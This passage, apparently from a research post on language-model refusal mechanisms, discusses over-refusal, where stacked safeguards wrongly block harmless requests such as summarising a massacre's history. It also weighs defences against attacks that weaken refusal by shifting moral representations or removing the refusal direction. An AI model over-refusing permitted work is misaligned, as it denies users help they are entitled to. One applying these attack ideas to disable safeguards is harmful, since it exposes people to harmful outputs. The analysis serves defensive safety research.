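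A model may be able to have more than one route to refusal, since Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that controlled refusal in GPT-OSS. But each added route can also add unnecessary refusals. If either of two safeguards can block an answer, and each wrongly blocks a different 3% of harmless requests, together they block 6% of them.

### Connecting refusal to moral knowledge

Models often retain information about harm that they don't use when deciding whether to refuse. Making refusal depend on more of this knowledge could help with requests unlike the examples in safety training, but it could also give an attacker one representation to change instead of many. The balance differs between the three defences:

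| What the defence protects | What it relies on | Effect of making refusal depend more on moral knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal decision | Different refusals share a mechanism | Could help a few examples protect more kinds of refusal, but a change in moral judgment could weaken them all |
| Moral representations | Refusal depends on them | Would probably strengthen the defence, and also an attack that reverses the vectors |
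| Several independent safeguards | The safeguards fail separately | Helps if moral knowledge is an additional safeguard, but harms if every safeguard comes to depend on it |

Whether an attack on one signal stops a model from refusing also depends on how the model combines its signals. Let h measure how harmful an answer would be and m how immoral the request seems. Suppose one model refuses when h + m is above 4, and another refuses when either h or m is above 2. A request for help with fraud has h = 3 and m = 3, so both models refuse it. If an attacker lowers m by 4, the sum falls from 6 to 2 and the first model complies. The second still refuses because h is still 3.

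The second model is harder to attack but refuses more harmless requests. For example, a request to summarise the history of a massacre might have h = 0 and m = 3. The first model answers it because the sum is only 3, but the second refuses. In both models, an attacker who can remove the final refusal direction could still disable refusals without changing h or m.
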